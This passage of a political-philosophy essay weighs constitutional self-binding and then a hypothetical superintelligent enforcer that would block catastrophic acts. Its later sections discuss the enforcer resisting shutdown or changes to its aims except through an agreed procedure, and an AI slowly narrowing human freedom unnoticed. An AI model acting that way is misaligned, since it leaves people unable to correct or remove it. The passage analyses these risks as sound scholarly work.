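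Kis replies that this is true only where the available procedures are equally good. He gives the example of simple societies, which can trace descent through either the father or the mother, so long as everyone does the same. But suppose that one way of counting votes regularly leads a village to build bridges where the river floods. If the village gives up that method, it doesn't rule out any particular site, but it deliberately accepts a disability, because it can no longer make a class of bad decisions that only the old method would have allowed. Kis's reply works only if somebody can say which procedures are better, and Waldron's main objection makes that seem impossible.

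Ulysses wants different things before and during the Sirens' song, and his earlier self is clearly the one to side with, but a people has no such pair of selves. Suppose that the founders entrench freedom of speech, and that forty years later a majority wants to ban racist abuse. That majority may have thought calmly and carefully about the question and concluded that freedom of speech does not cover abuse. In that case, only the spread of opinion has changed. Calling the founders the people's sober self and the later majority its drunken one takes a side in the argument. Coelho Neto and Fontes restate this objection in *Who Will Decide Ulisses' Future?* (2025), describing such conflicts as being between legitimate democratic convictions.

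Waldron accepts that societies panic, but he thinks panics are short, so a rule that delays the final vote would deal with them and leave the majority in charge. He also dislikes what he calls the predatory view of human nature, in which majorities are always about to oppress someone, and he finds it strange to combine that view with a belief in human rights.

The objection is powerful, but it also applies to legislatures, which Waldron does not want. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, pointed out that a legislature is not the people either. The United States then had more than 260 million inhabitants and 535 members of Congress, and nobody outside Congress voted on its bills. If disagreement prevents nine judges from speaking for a people, it is hard to see how 535 politicians can do so. Even the electorate differs from the people, in Eisgruber's view, because "voter" is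 a kind of office with its own incentives. A voter picks from a short list of candidates, anonymously and without giving reasons, and knows that one ballot will almost certainly change nothing. The same person would have to behave quite differently on a jury.

Waldron's remaining objection is that a constitution's enforcers have to use their own judgment. Ulysses gave his crew orders so exact that they hardly needed to think, but a judge who has to apply a phrase such as "equal protection" has no such orders. The judge is more like a friend whom the drinker has told to do whatever a responsible person would do. That instruction lets the friend decide what happens to the drinker, which might include keeping his keys until Thursday.

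The philosopher Wil Waluchow accepted much of this but still defended the Ulysses comparison. His *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005) describes a charter of rights as something that judges develop case by case, as they develop the common law. People may adopt one because they know that their judgment is fallible and want someone less encumbered to review it. They need not think that they have found the truth about rights or that their successors will be predators. This makes self-binding no longer arrogant, but judges still make the decisions, as the friend does about the keys. Kis points out that members of parliament raise the same difficulty, since they vote according to their convictions and take no orders from the people who elected them. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives has sold itself into servitude. Waldron disagrees with Rousseau, so he too must explain how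 a people can hand decisions to others and still govern itself.

### Elster's retraction

Elster begins the part of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) on constitutions by noting that many writers have held the self-binding view. He gives an early example from Spinoza, who observed that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal an established law. Elster went on to reject his own earlier version of the idea, which compared elections to self-binding. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind," he wrote, in a passage that Rothwell quotes. He thought he had wrongly explained elections by one of their useful effects. Elections may calm voters down, but it does not follow that voters set them up for that purpose.

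Elster also came to think that constitutions may bind other people rather than those who make them. Spinoza's example, from the Book of Daniel, illustrates this better than Spinoza intended. Ministers who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a decree that he cannot revoke, and when he tries to save Daniel they hold him to it. The king has formally bound himself, but his ministers have used the decree to get what they want. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, a friend of Elster's, had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. An individual may have one part that plans for the long run and another that wants a cigarette, but a society, Elster wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", so no group within it has a natural claim to speak for the whole.

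Some defenders reply that the people is a single body that lasts through time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared citizens to members of a team, who share in its defeats even if they argued against the tactics. Rothwell finds this the weaker of the usual defences, and it would not have satisfied the debtor, who had never joined the creditors' team. Another common reply is that each generation adopts the constitution by leaving it alone. Elster rules this out because he requires that binding oneself be an act, and a person can prefer to stay in a situation without ever having chosen to enter it.

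A better reply starts from cases where everyone both binds and is bound. Kis describes states that set up an international human rights court as tying their hands together, since each submits to supervision and helps to supervise the rest. Seip may be right that each state mainly wants to restrain its neighbours, but to do so it must also restrain itself. This is self-binding in a full sense for the states that sign, but less so for their citizens' grandchildren, who had no part in the agreement.

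Elster also doubted whether constitutions bind at all. Madison shared this doubt in the *Federalist Papers*, where he questioned whether "parchment barriers" would hold against the encroaching spirit of power. A dieter can give the larder key to a neighbour, but a constitution is enforced by judges and soldiers who belong to the society it binds, and it will not last if enough of them want it gone.

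Rothwell answers that Elster took the idea of constraint too literally. A constitution changes what an act amounts to, even though it can't physically stop anyone. If a president stays on after his term, his citizens, allies and trading partners see it as a grave act, whereas in a country without term limits he would only be a long-serving president. This is true, and it fits Elster's own observation that a bond can work by giving an act worse consequences for whoever commits it. But the effect depends on people still caring about the constitution, which was supposed to hold even if those same people changed their minds. So Elster is still right that a society lacks an outside enforcer.

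### Epistemic asymmetry

In a more ambitious reply to Waldron, Kis grants that a people is divided and that judges do not take exact orders, but argues that self-binding needs neither a lucid self nor an obedient crew. He treats the Ulysses story as one version of a more general arrangement, in which someone who has to make decisions that fit together authorizes a separate agent to hold him to a better way of making them, and keeps that agent under control. Ulysses did this by giving his sober decision priority over his later one and by issuing precise orders, but others can do it differently.

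Kis replaces the contrast between a lucid state of mind and an irrational one with epistemic asymmetry, which exists when one decision procedure is more likely than its feasible alternatives to let correct decisions through. Because the comparison is between procedures, the argument does not assume that the founders were wiser than their descendants, and it allows that everyone may be sane and public-spirited at all times.

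Kis argues that this makes a constitution more democratic as well as more accurate. His argument depends on his view of self-government, which requires that citizens together rule their officials and that the laws treat each citizen with equal concern and respect. A citizen may lose a vote and believe the result is wrong. If the majority could have used a more reliable procedure and preferred not to, she has grounds to suspect that it likes the old procedure's mistakes because it benefits from them. She is then not an equal partner in the decision. If no better procedure was feasible, she has merely lost, and she can still regard the decision as one that her community reached in good faith.

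To show that such asymmetries exist, Kis compares parliaments with direct popular votes. The best argument for direct voting is a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and they decide independently, then the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time among 101 voters and more than 99.9 percent of the time among 1,001. This seems to favor letting everybody vote on everything.

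But the probability may not stay at 0.55, because it depends on how well informed the voters are, and becoming informed takes time that they could spend on their work or their children. A voter who becomes better informed gains the improvement in her judgment multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result. Suppose that everyone else votes as if by tossing a coin, which makes a tie as likely as possible. One member of a parliament of 501 then decides the outcome about once in 28 votes, and one citizen among 50 million about once in 9,000. If opinion leans either way, the citizen's chance is far smaller. It is therefore reasonable for her to stay fairly ignorant.

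Kis thinks that voters' errors on complicated questions tend to run in one direction instead of harmlessly cancelling out. Taxpayers who don't see the full cost of public services, for example, will regularly ask for too many of them. People also misjudge the interests of groups whose lives are unlike their own, and he gives the example of voters deciding on same-sex marriage without knowing what such partnerships mean to the people in them. Condorcet's theorem implies that when the average voter is less than 50% likely to be right, a majority vote tends to become less reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 0.45 probability of being right, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand votes.

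Members of parliament have better reasons to inform themselves than ordinary citizens do. Public affairs are their job, they can buy expert advice with public money, and their votes have some chance of affecting the outcome. They also need support beyond their own circle, which gives them a motive to listen to people unlike themselves. A few hundred members can hold a debate with an agenda, deadlines and amendments, which millions of citizens can't do. Public discussion still matters because parliament draws on it, but Kis claims that parliament makes better use of its results than the public does.

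### Control after the fact

Even a reliable parliament could dominate its people. Kis approaches this danger through an imaginary voting machine that occasionally, at random, counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. The machine treats all voters equally, since none can predict when it will reverse the votes. But they would rightly feel insulted, because it ignores what they meant by their votes. Self-government therefore requires more than equality. It also requires positive responsiveness, which means that a vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win.

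Representation breaks this rule indirectly. Suppose a voter wants a certain policy. One party promises to adopt it unconditionally, and another promises to adopt it only under certain conditions. She votes for the first party, which wins, reconsiders and honestly decides that the policy should never go ahead. Her vote has made the policy less likely, because the other party would still have adopted it under some conditions. Binding the first party to its promise would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the party from using its better information, which was the reason for having representatives.

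Kis's solution is that citizens' control must bind representatives, as an order would, but need not do so in advance. Citizens judge what representatives have done, and can then overrule the decision or remove those who made it. For parliaments, removal is the main method. Losing an election doesn't repeal any law, but the prospect of losing affects members every day, and they can judge their chances from protests, newspapers and letters. This is Kis's control condition, that those who authorize an enforcer can still remove or overrule it.

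The same two ideas extend the argument from parliaments to courts. Politicians' dependence on voters can cause harm even when everyone means well. Suppose a governing party knows that a popular measure is unfair to a minority, but believes that refusing to pass it would hand power to a rival that would do much more harm. The party may reasonably give in. Such mistakes are tolerable in ordinary policy, but when they concern someone's basic rights, that person is no longer an equal member of the community. She can complain that the rules of electoral competition gave even decent politicians a reason to wrong her.

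Judges whom voters cannot remove have no such reason. A court must also hear a single plaintiff in whom a parliament would take no interest, and address her arguments in detail. Kis therefore holds that a parliament subject to judicial review is less likely to violate equal membership than a parliament alone. Because a power to dismiss judges for their rulings would restore the pressure that their independence removes, the control condition has to be met by overruling them instead. A broad and lasting coalition can amend the constitution, and a smaller majority can pass a revised version of a law the court struck down, which makes the judges reconsider. Waluchow mentions a more direct method in Canada, where section 33 of the constitution lets a legislature keep a law in force for five years at a time even if it conflicts with certain rights.

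### How much of Waldron's case remains

Waldron had a reply to this kind of argument before Kis made it. People disagree about rights and about who reasons well about them. As *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* recounts, some people trust those with a stake in the matter, and others trust the common sense of ordinary citizens. Some would ask a moral philosopher, while others think academic hair-splitting makes everything worse. Telling people to give the decision to whoever is most likely to be right doesn't help them if they disagree about who that is.

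Kis responds that we can have evidence about procedures without agreeing about results. We can know that a jury that heard both sides is more reliable than a jury that heard only one, even if we don't know whether the defendant did it. This seems right, and it is enough for comparing parliaments with referendums, since that comparison rests on fairly plain facts about time, money and incentives. The evidence about courts is less clear. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks judges are good at moral questions because they face detailed cases every day and have secure jobs. Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, considers the possibility that they have no such advantage because of the institutional setting in which they work, rather than any moral failing. Kis himself says that whether judicial review does better is an empirical question, which would need testing over long periods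 in many democracies.

Waldron cannot settle the matter by treating majority rule as the neutral choice. Eisgruber argues that it is one controversial idea of equal respect among others, and that almost everybody rejects its unrestricted form. Waldron, like anyone who recommends a way of deciding, has to defend it on its merits. So Kis shows that submitting to a court is the same kind of act as submitting to a parliament, and that disagreement does not rule out either one, but he does not show that any particular court deserves submission.

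Kis also understates a cost. Waldron allowed that an elected body may decide badly about democracy itself, but then citizens can console themselves that "at least they made their own mistake". When a court makes the mistake, they lose that consolation unless they can overrule it in practice. In the United States, where thirteen states can block an amendment, a 60 percent majority may think a ruling wrong for decades and be unable to change it. Kis says that amendment must be quite difficult, though not so difficult as to exclude a broad and enduring majority. That leaves a wide range of difficulty, and a people governs itself more at the easier end.

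### Commitments nobody chose

All these writers assume that a commitment has to be one's own doing. Waldron and Elster object that constitutional commitments don't meet this condition, and their opponents look for a sense in which they do. Rothwell's dissertation calls the shared assumption the agent-dependent condition and argues that it is mistaken. She traces it partly to Elster, whose theory dealt with individuals trying to guard against their own weakness. Such people do bind themselves, but it doesn't follow that commitments in general must be self-imposed.

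Rothwell holds that commitments are either natural, arising from the way the world is, or social, arising from human practices and concepts. A person can have either kind without consenting to it, and can then choose to fulfil, break or undo it. A constitution therefore commits people born under it, just as they have obligations to parents they did not choose, and it is still a precommitment even though it binds people other than its makers. Rothwell thinks constitutional precommitment is undemocratic, and that this is the point of having it.

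This makes much of the argument about whether the people, in some extended sense, once gave its word unnecessary. But it cannot show that limits contribute to self-government, because a conquered province also has commitments it never chose, and nobody would say that it governs itself. If Rothwell is right, a constitution can commit the unborn without their permission, and whether they govern themselves depends on what they can later do about the commitment. In practice that brings her close to Kis, because to undo a commitment a people needs something like the power to remove or overrule whoever enforces it.

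### The federation under Kis's two conditions

Suppose that the federation puts its charter to a vote and 80 percent of its citizens approve. Waldron would say that the vote alone does not make the charter democratic. A people can vote for a dictatorship, and democratic principles may even require that it get one, but the dictatorship would still be undemocratic. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, partly agrees. On this account, an electoral law is democratic because of its content, however it came into force. But the democratic status of rights unrelated to the form of government, such as environmental rights, depends mainly on how people adopted them. A vote could therefore give democratic standing to the ban on releasing a lethal pathogen, but not to a clause that put the enforcer beyond anyone's reach, since that clause would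 be about who rules.

A superintelligence would satisfy epistemic asymmetry more easily than any court. Judges have to decide what equality requires, and people of good will disagree about that. A superintelligence would have to judge, for example, whether a certain virus could kill everyone, which is mostly a question of fact, and hardly anybody wants that to happen. It would also offer the kind of evidence of reliability that Kis accepts, because it would have far more information than any ministry and would not be running for office. Waldron's remedy for panic is to delay the final vote, which would help little against a missile already on its launcher.

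The case is weaker for planetary technologies. Suppose engineers want to release self-replicating machines to clean the oceans, and the superintelligence predicts that nobody could ever recall them. It may well be better than anyone else at making that prediction. But to apply the charter, it also has to decide how small the chance of recall must be to count as zero, and citizens might reasonably accept a risk that it would refuse. When it stops a missile, it acts much like Ulysses's crew, who carried out the orders they had been given. Here it has to act as a judge, and knowing more about engineering doesn't give it a better claim to decide what risks a people should take.

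A superintelligent backstop would also change Elster's problem, because a whole society could for the first time entrust the enforcement of its commitments to something outside itself. Even an international court consists of people from the states under it and relies on those states to carry out its rulings. A superintelligence need not share a population's fear or ambition, and if it controlled the means of enforcement, it would not depend on the population's help.

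But a backstop strong enough to bind a people would also be hard for them to remove. Elster worried that a society can always undo its own constraints, while Kis requires that it be able to. A constitutional court addresses both concerns tolerably well, because amendments are slow to pass and judges have no army to resist them. Citizens can also defy a court, as they sometimes do, and accept the consequences. An effective backstop would leave no room for defiance over the three acts, so their only recourse would be the federation's power to overrule it or withdraw its mandate. Overruling after the fact suits a backstop that only blocks actions, since people could later lift a mistaken ban on the machines but could not recall the machines. However, a vote to lift the ban could come from panic or manipulation, and nobody has a sure way to tell that from a real change of mind.

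Suppose the vote is genuine and the charter says it is final. The superintelligence, built to keep to its mandate, stands down. The federation gets its way, but only because the enforcer complied. The federation could not have forced it to. It is still unsettled whether this is control in Kis's sense, and whether any control can survive so large a gap in ability.

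## How a backstop could widen the range of safe choices

A federation needs a strong reason to appoint an enforcer that it cannot force to stand down. The obvious reason is to save lives, but this has no special connection with democracy, since a good king saves lives too. To resemble the limits that Holmes defended, a backstop must also let a people do things that would otherwise be too dangerous. Even a sea wall can do this, by letting a town build on land that used to flood.

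The argument's first premise, which few people dispute, is that extinction or irreversible collapse would end all later choices, so a people that wants to keep governing itself has reason to avoid both, whatever else its members want. The second, more controversial premise is that technology will enable a small number of people to cause such a catastrophe.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy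 would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and deterrence would fail because some people do not care what happens to them. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be eight thousand such people in a world of eight billion.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The federation's charter sets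 a higher threshold, so its backstop would not intervene in some of the disasters that worry Bostrom.

A backstop would also be useless against some black balls. It works well when there is a single act to block, such as the release of a plague or a first strike by a state that fears being struck. But Bostrom describes a much worse version of global warming, in which millions of people each do a little harm for a small gain. An enforcer would have no single act to stop, and rationing everybody's fuel for decades would make it a ruler rather than a backstop. In other cases nobody knows that the act is dangerous. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A superintelligence might have caught the mistake, but it would have had to stop an experiment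 that all the human experts thought they understood.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. The case for a backstop therefore starts from the question of what a people can do if there are black balls in the urn.

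### Life without protection

Bostrom thinks that halting all invention is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Avoiding particular lines of research is more sensible, but it works only if everyone avoids them. Changing people's motives would not help much either. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because for many such weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough.

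The remaining option is policing, as in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record and upload what the wearer does. Software classifies the recordings, and officers in large monitoring stations review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. It would have to exist before the danger appeared, since a blogger might publish the recipe for a weapon within days of the discovery behind it. Bostrom acknowledges that even a system kept on standby creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and he leaves open whether the protection would be worth it.

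A people without a backstop may have to give up whole fields of research or watch its own members very closely. An enforcer that could stop a disaster at the last moment seems to remove this dilemma.

But an enforcer cannot stop a release it does not know about. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online proposal for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between states, admits this. The proposal expects invasions to be easy to see and bioterrorism to be harder, and guesses that light surveillance would be enough for both. Much of the argument depends on that guess.

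A better answer is to ask who does the watching. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, distinguishes surveillance from above, surveillance in both directions, and a network of automatic agents that reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something on an agreed list. Automatic agents would replace the freedom officer, but people would still have to wear the tag. A less encouraging precedent is ThinThread, a monitoring system that William Binney started at the National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 11, 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. A backstop would thus reduce the need for people to watch one another, but the means of watching would still exist, and somebody might want to use them.

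### The last possible moment

Control engineers have a precise version of the enforcer that waits, called a safety filter, which they put between a machine and whoever is steering it. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns assisted driving in motorsport, describes a filter that blocks an action only if it would compromise future safety. The engineer specifies a failure set, which contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision with a wall. The maximal safe set contains every state from which at least one course of action will keep the car out of the failure set forever.

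Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes a function V(x) that is positive when the car is inside the safe set, zero at its edge, and negative when nothing can prevent a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the least restrictive filter that guarantees safety. The driver keeps full control until the car is about to leave the safe set, and then the safety controller takes over.

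How far from the wall the filter must act depends on the car's brakes. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres. With brakes half as strong it needs 50, so the filter has to act twice as far from the wall. If its sensors may be wrong by 10 metres, it has to act 10 metres earlier still. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) counts a state as doomed if the robot will fail despite its own best efforts, so the point of no return depends on what the rescuer can do.

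The faster an enforcer can stop a plague, the less it has to forbid. An enforcer that could neutralize any virus within an hour of its release would have to forbid almost nothing, while one that needed a month would have to stop people from making the virus. Accuracy matters as much as speed. An enforcer that could not tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory would have to license both, and would probably close some of each. Suppose that laboratories perform a million experiments a year, that one of them would be catastrophic, and that the enforcer wrongly flags one harmless experiment in a thousand. It would then block about a thousand harmless experiments for every catastrophic one.

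So a weaker enforcer must step in earlier and forbid more. Making a backstop less capable may make it less frightening, but it also leaves people less free, because the freedom it allows them depends on the same gap in capability that makes it hard to control. People could keep more control over a guardian only slightly stronger than themselves, but they would have to live under more rules. A very capable enforcer can wait until the last moment to act, but its ability does not guarantee that it will, since it can also interfere in everything.

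Waiting also has a drawback, because near the edge of the safe set a least restrictive filter may switch suddenly from doing nothing to braking or swerving as hard as it can. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a smoother filter, which chooses the safe action closest to what the driver wanted. The political equivalent is an enforcer that intervenes only as much as it must to prevent the disaster. The night watchman would first tell a state preparing an invasion that it could not succeed. Only if the state went ahead would the watchman destroy its weapons, without injuring anyone.

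A late intervention also leaves little time to discover that the enforcer has misread the situation. Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 airliner to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed about to stall. As *Dateline 1st January 2036* (2024) recounts, it did this regardless of what the pilots were doing, and safety engineers warned that it could be dangerous if the sensors gave faulty readings. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people despite the override Boeing had provided. MCAS was crude, and a superintelligence would presumably check its sensors, but the example shows that an emergency power to overrule people can itself cause an emergency.

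Slower human deliberation may not be a real alternative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the inventions and crises of the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If AI speeds up research this much, a people might well want an enforcer that can act within minutes. But the same work warns that some dangers will arrive before any superintelligence people can trust, and a backstop can do nothing about those.

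### Preserving options and creating trust

In Holmes's terms, a backstop would mainly keep later choices open, as a ban on slavery does. Its makers would not have to guess what their descendants will value, beyond wanting to exist and to make their own decisions. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls a related goal "viatopia", which Wiblin, summarizing an interview with him, describes as a state from which society can steer itself toward something truly good. The advantage of aiming for this intermediate state is that no one has to know yet what the final one should be.

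This justification is strongest for the pathogen and the nuclear war. It is weaker for the self-replicating machines, because banning them might also rule out an option that later generations would have wanted. An irreversible technology is not always fatal, and the backstop would have to forbid it before anyone knew whether it was.

A backstop might also create trust between rival states. Suppose two states each have missiles that could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, and neither wants a war. Each knows the other may strike out of fear, so each has a reason to strike first. If both are certain that an enforcer would block any launch, that reason disappears. They could then disarm, and Bostrom notes that eliminating most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. As with Bodin's king and his critics, a limit on what each can do makes the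 other willing to cooperate.

Such trust depends on both rivals believing that the enforcer is impartial. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* therefore proposes that the major powers agree on a written list of duties and verify that the developers trained the system on that list, with no hidden loyalty to one side. It also considers an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, if China would not otherwise sign. If a rival could not verify the system, building it could be more dangerous than not building it, because a state that expected its enemy to gain a permanent advantage might attack while it still could.

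However, a backstop could protect existing self-government but would not be constitutive of it. The villagers needed a rule for counting votes to choose a site for their bridge, but they did not need a superintelligence. The federation approved its charter through its existing procedures, so it could already make decisions. People do have to be alive to vote, but survival, like having air to breathe, does not give a group a collective will.

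### What the numbers would have to be

Some simple arithmetic shows when the protection would be worth its danger. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any decade, e the share of catastrophes that the backstop would prevent, and q the chance per decade that the backstop itself ends self-government, whether through a fault, capture by a faction or a mandate that keeps growing. Without the backstop, the risk per decade is p. With it, the risk is

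(1 − e)p + q.

The backstop therefore reduces the total risk only if q is less than e times p. (Adding the terms ignores the chance that both disasters happen in the same decade, which is negligible when the numbers are small.)

The following figures are illustrative. If p is 1 percent, a people has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of getting through a thousand years, or about 37 percent. If the backstop prevents 90 percent of catastrophes and q is 0.1 percent, the risk per decade falls to 0.2 percent, and the chance of getting through a thousand years with self-government intact rises to about 82 percent. In this example, the backstop makes the people safer only if q is below 0.9 percent.

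This calculation treats extinction and permanent subjection as equally bad. Many people would rather live under an unaccountable machine than not live at all, and for them q could be somewhat higher. But some forms of subjection, such as Yudkowsky's "hell polis", could be worse than extinction.

The calculation also spreads q evenly over the decades, although much of the danger would probably come when people first switch the system on. Suppose the launch itself carries an extra 10 percent chance of ending self-government, and the other figures stay the same. Over a thousand years, the people still has a much better chance of remaining self-governing with the backstop, about 74 percent. But the gain takes about thirteen decades to make up for the danger of the launch. By this measure, everybody alive at the launch would be worse off for the sake of people born a century later. Holmes's generation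 A gave up very little when it banned slavery, but here it would be taking a considerable risk for generation C, probably without being able to ask whether C wanted it to.

Much of the appeal of a superintelligent enforcer comes from how bad the human substitutes look, so the comparison should also include what people would do without a backstop. They might build the High-tech Panopticon and accept a risk to self-government from their own police. If this prevented 60 percent of catastrophes but had a 0.5 percent chance per decade of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be 0.9 percent, hardly better than doing nothing. A backstop would be preferable if q were below 0.8 percent.

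### A number nobody can measure

Nobody knows q, and there is no record of past backstops from which to estimate it. An engineer might try to calculate it from the design, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability must also account for the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose the designers calculate that q is one in 100,000, but there is a one in twenty chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is 10 percent. Then q is about 0.5 percent, roughly 500 times their estimate. If the chance of a mistake were one in ten, q would be just over 1 percent, and the backstop in the example would do more harm than good.

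Physicists have already faced this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The physics may be excellent, but nobody can be that sure they made no error. A machine-checked proof would help catch errors in the reasoning, but not false assumptions about the world.

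*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people cannot avoid acting on imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* were right to speak up, even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. This answers anyone who would ignore p because it is uncertain, but it does not favour the backstop in particular, because it applies equally to poorly understood risks of extinction and poorly understood risks from the enforcer.

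The formula still shows what a defender of the backstop has to believe. If p is only 0.01 percent per decade, q must be below 0.009 percent, or about one in 11,000, and no honest designer could promise that. If p is 10 percent, a q of several percent would be tolerable. The case therefore depends on the danger being large, and Hanson and Bostrom disagree about whether it is. Another difficulty is that self-government may not end on a particular date. *On visions of a good future for humanity* considers the possibility that an AI would at first leave people free in areas that mattered less to it, and narrow that freedom so slowly that they noticed too late. A people could believe for several decades that they still governed themselves after they had lost the ability to do so.

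### A hundred proposals

The backstop is supposed to give people more choices as well as help them survive. Suppose a people has a hundred proposals before it. Sixty are safe without help, thirty are safe only with a backstop, and ten are so dangerous that the backstop forbids them. A prudent people would choose from sixty proposals without the backstop and from ninety with a perfect one. These figures are also invented, but they show how much depends on the backstop's accuracy. If it wrongly blocks a third of the ninety, the people has accepted an overseer without gaining any choices.

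A weaker enforcer might make only ten of the thirty proposals safe, because the rest would go wrong faster than it could respond. It might also have to forbid fifteen of the original sixty, because it could not tell them from dangerous ones. The people would then have fifty-five proposals to choose from, fewer than they started with, though they might be safer than before.

Counting also has a well-known defect. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three plausible axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. First, all sets with one option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose. Second, two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Third, if one set offers at least as much freedom as another, it still does after the same new option is added to both. They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of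 options in them, a rule they called naive. By this rule, a traveller who can take a red train or a blue train is as free as one who can take a train or a bicycle.

The thirty extra proposals might be like the two trains. If they were all variations on one kind of virus research, and each was worth a fifth of an ordinary proposal, together they would add as much as six ordinary proposals. Wrongly blocking about 9 percent of everything would then cancel the gain. The ten forbidden proposals might also include the one that people wanted most.

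Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, took account of this by ranking sets according to both the person's preferences and the freedom of choice they offer. This is a sensible improvement for one person but harder to apply to a people. The economist Bervoets observes that the literature describes individuals choosing from sets of options. A people, like the villagers, has no single ranking of its options until it has a rule for combining its members' preferences. Its members also don't share equally in what becomes possible, since a citizen without a laboratory gains little from more freedom to experiment.

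The objection shows that the choices in the example should be weighted by how much they matter to self-government, but that weighting may favour the backstop. Bostrom argues that a state that refused to monitor its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy would endanger everyone else, rather like a failed state that shelters pirates. If a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, a backstop would let countries safely keep a right to privacy that would otherwise be too dangerous. A backstop may also make it safe to publish science openly, or for a small country to run its affairs in an unusual way. These choices matter more than another kind of virus research does, and they are the best reason to think a backstop could enlarge self-government.

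### The option to end it

The backstop might remove the very important option of getting rid of it. The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. That procedure would require a consensus of the world's major powers, so any one of them could presumably keep the system running against everyone else's wishes. The proposal at least avoids naming the powers, because a charter that named the United States and China might preserve their privileges long after they had stopped being major powers.

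An easier procedure would not completely solve the problem. Suppose the federation adopts all thirty of the proposals that are safe only with protection. It lets laboratories work freely and dismantles its human inspectorate. A generation later it wants to retire the backstop, and the charter allows this by a simple majority. Before it can safely do so, it must close the laboratories or train new inspectors. Retirement is still legal, but each choice the backstop made possible has made it harder. A prudent people would therefore keep some of its old precautions and gain fewer than thirty new choices.

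The opposite worry is that the backstop might be too easy to end. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short online essay about AI development in general, gives Homer's story a different ending, in which the crew unties Ulysses and he orders the ship back to the Sirens. A people that can retire its backstop can likewise release itself and return to the danger, which lowers e in the formula. If it cannot retire the backstop, e is higher, but it loses one of the options that self-government most needs. No procedure removes both problems entirely. A required delay, during which the federation restored its own defences, would reduce both, but the people would have to live under an unwanted enforcer until the delay ran out.

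### Many defences instead of one

Peterson and her co-authors would rather not have a single protector. They think civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines, and they want to strengthen the voluntary dealings within it rather than put a designed system above it. To defend against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, they favour what the engineer Eric Drexler called an "active shield", a large number of automatic defences that watch one another as well as the world. If one malfunctioned, the others would act against it. The designers would publish the plans in advance, and many countries would deploy the system at the same time.

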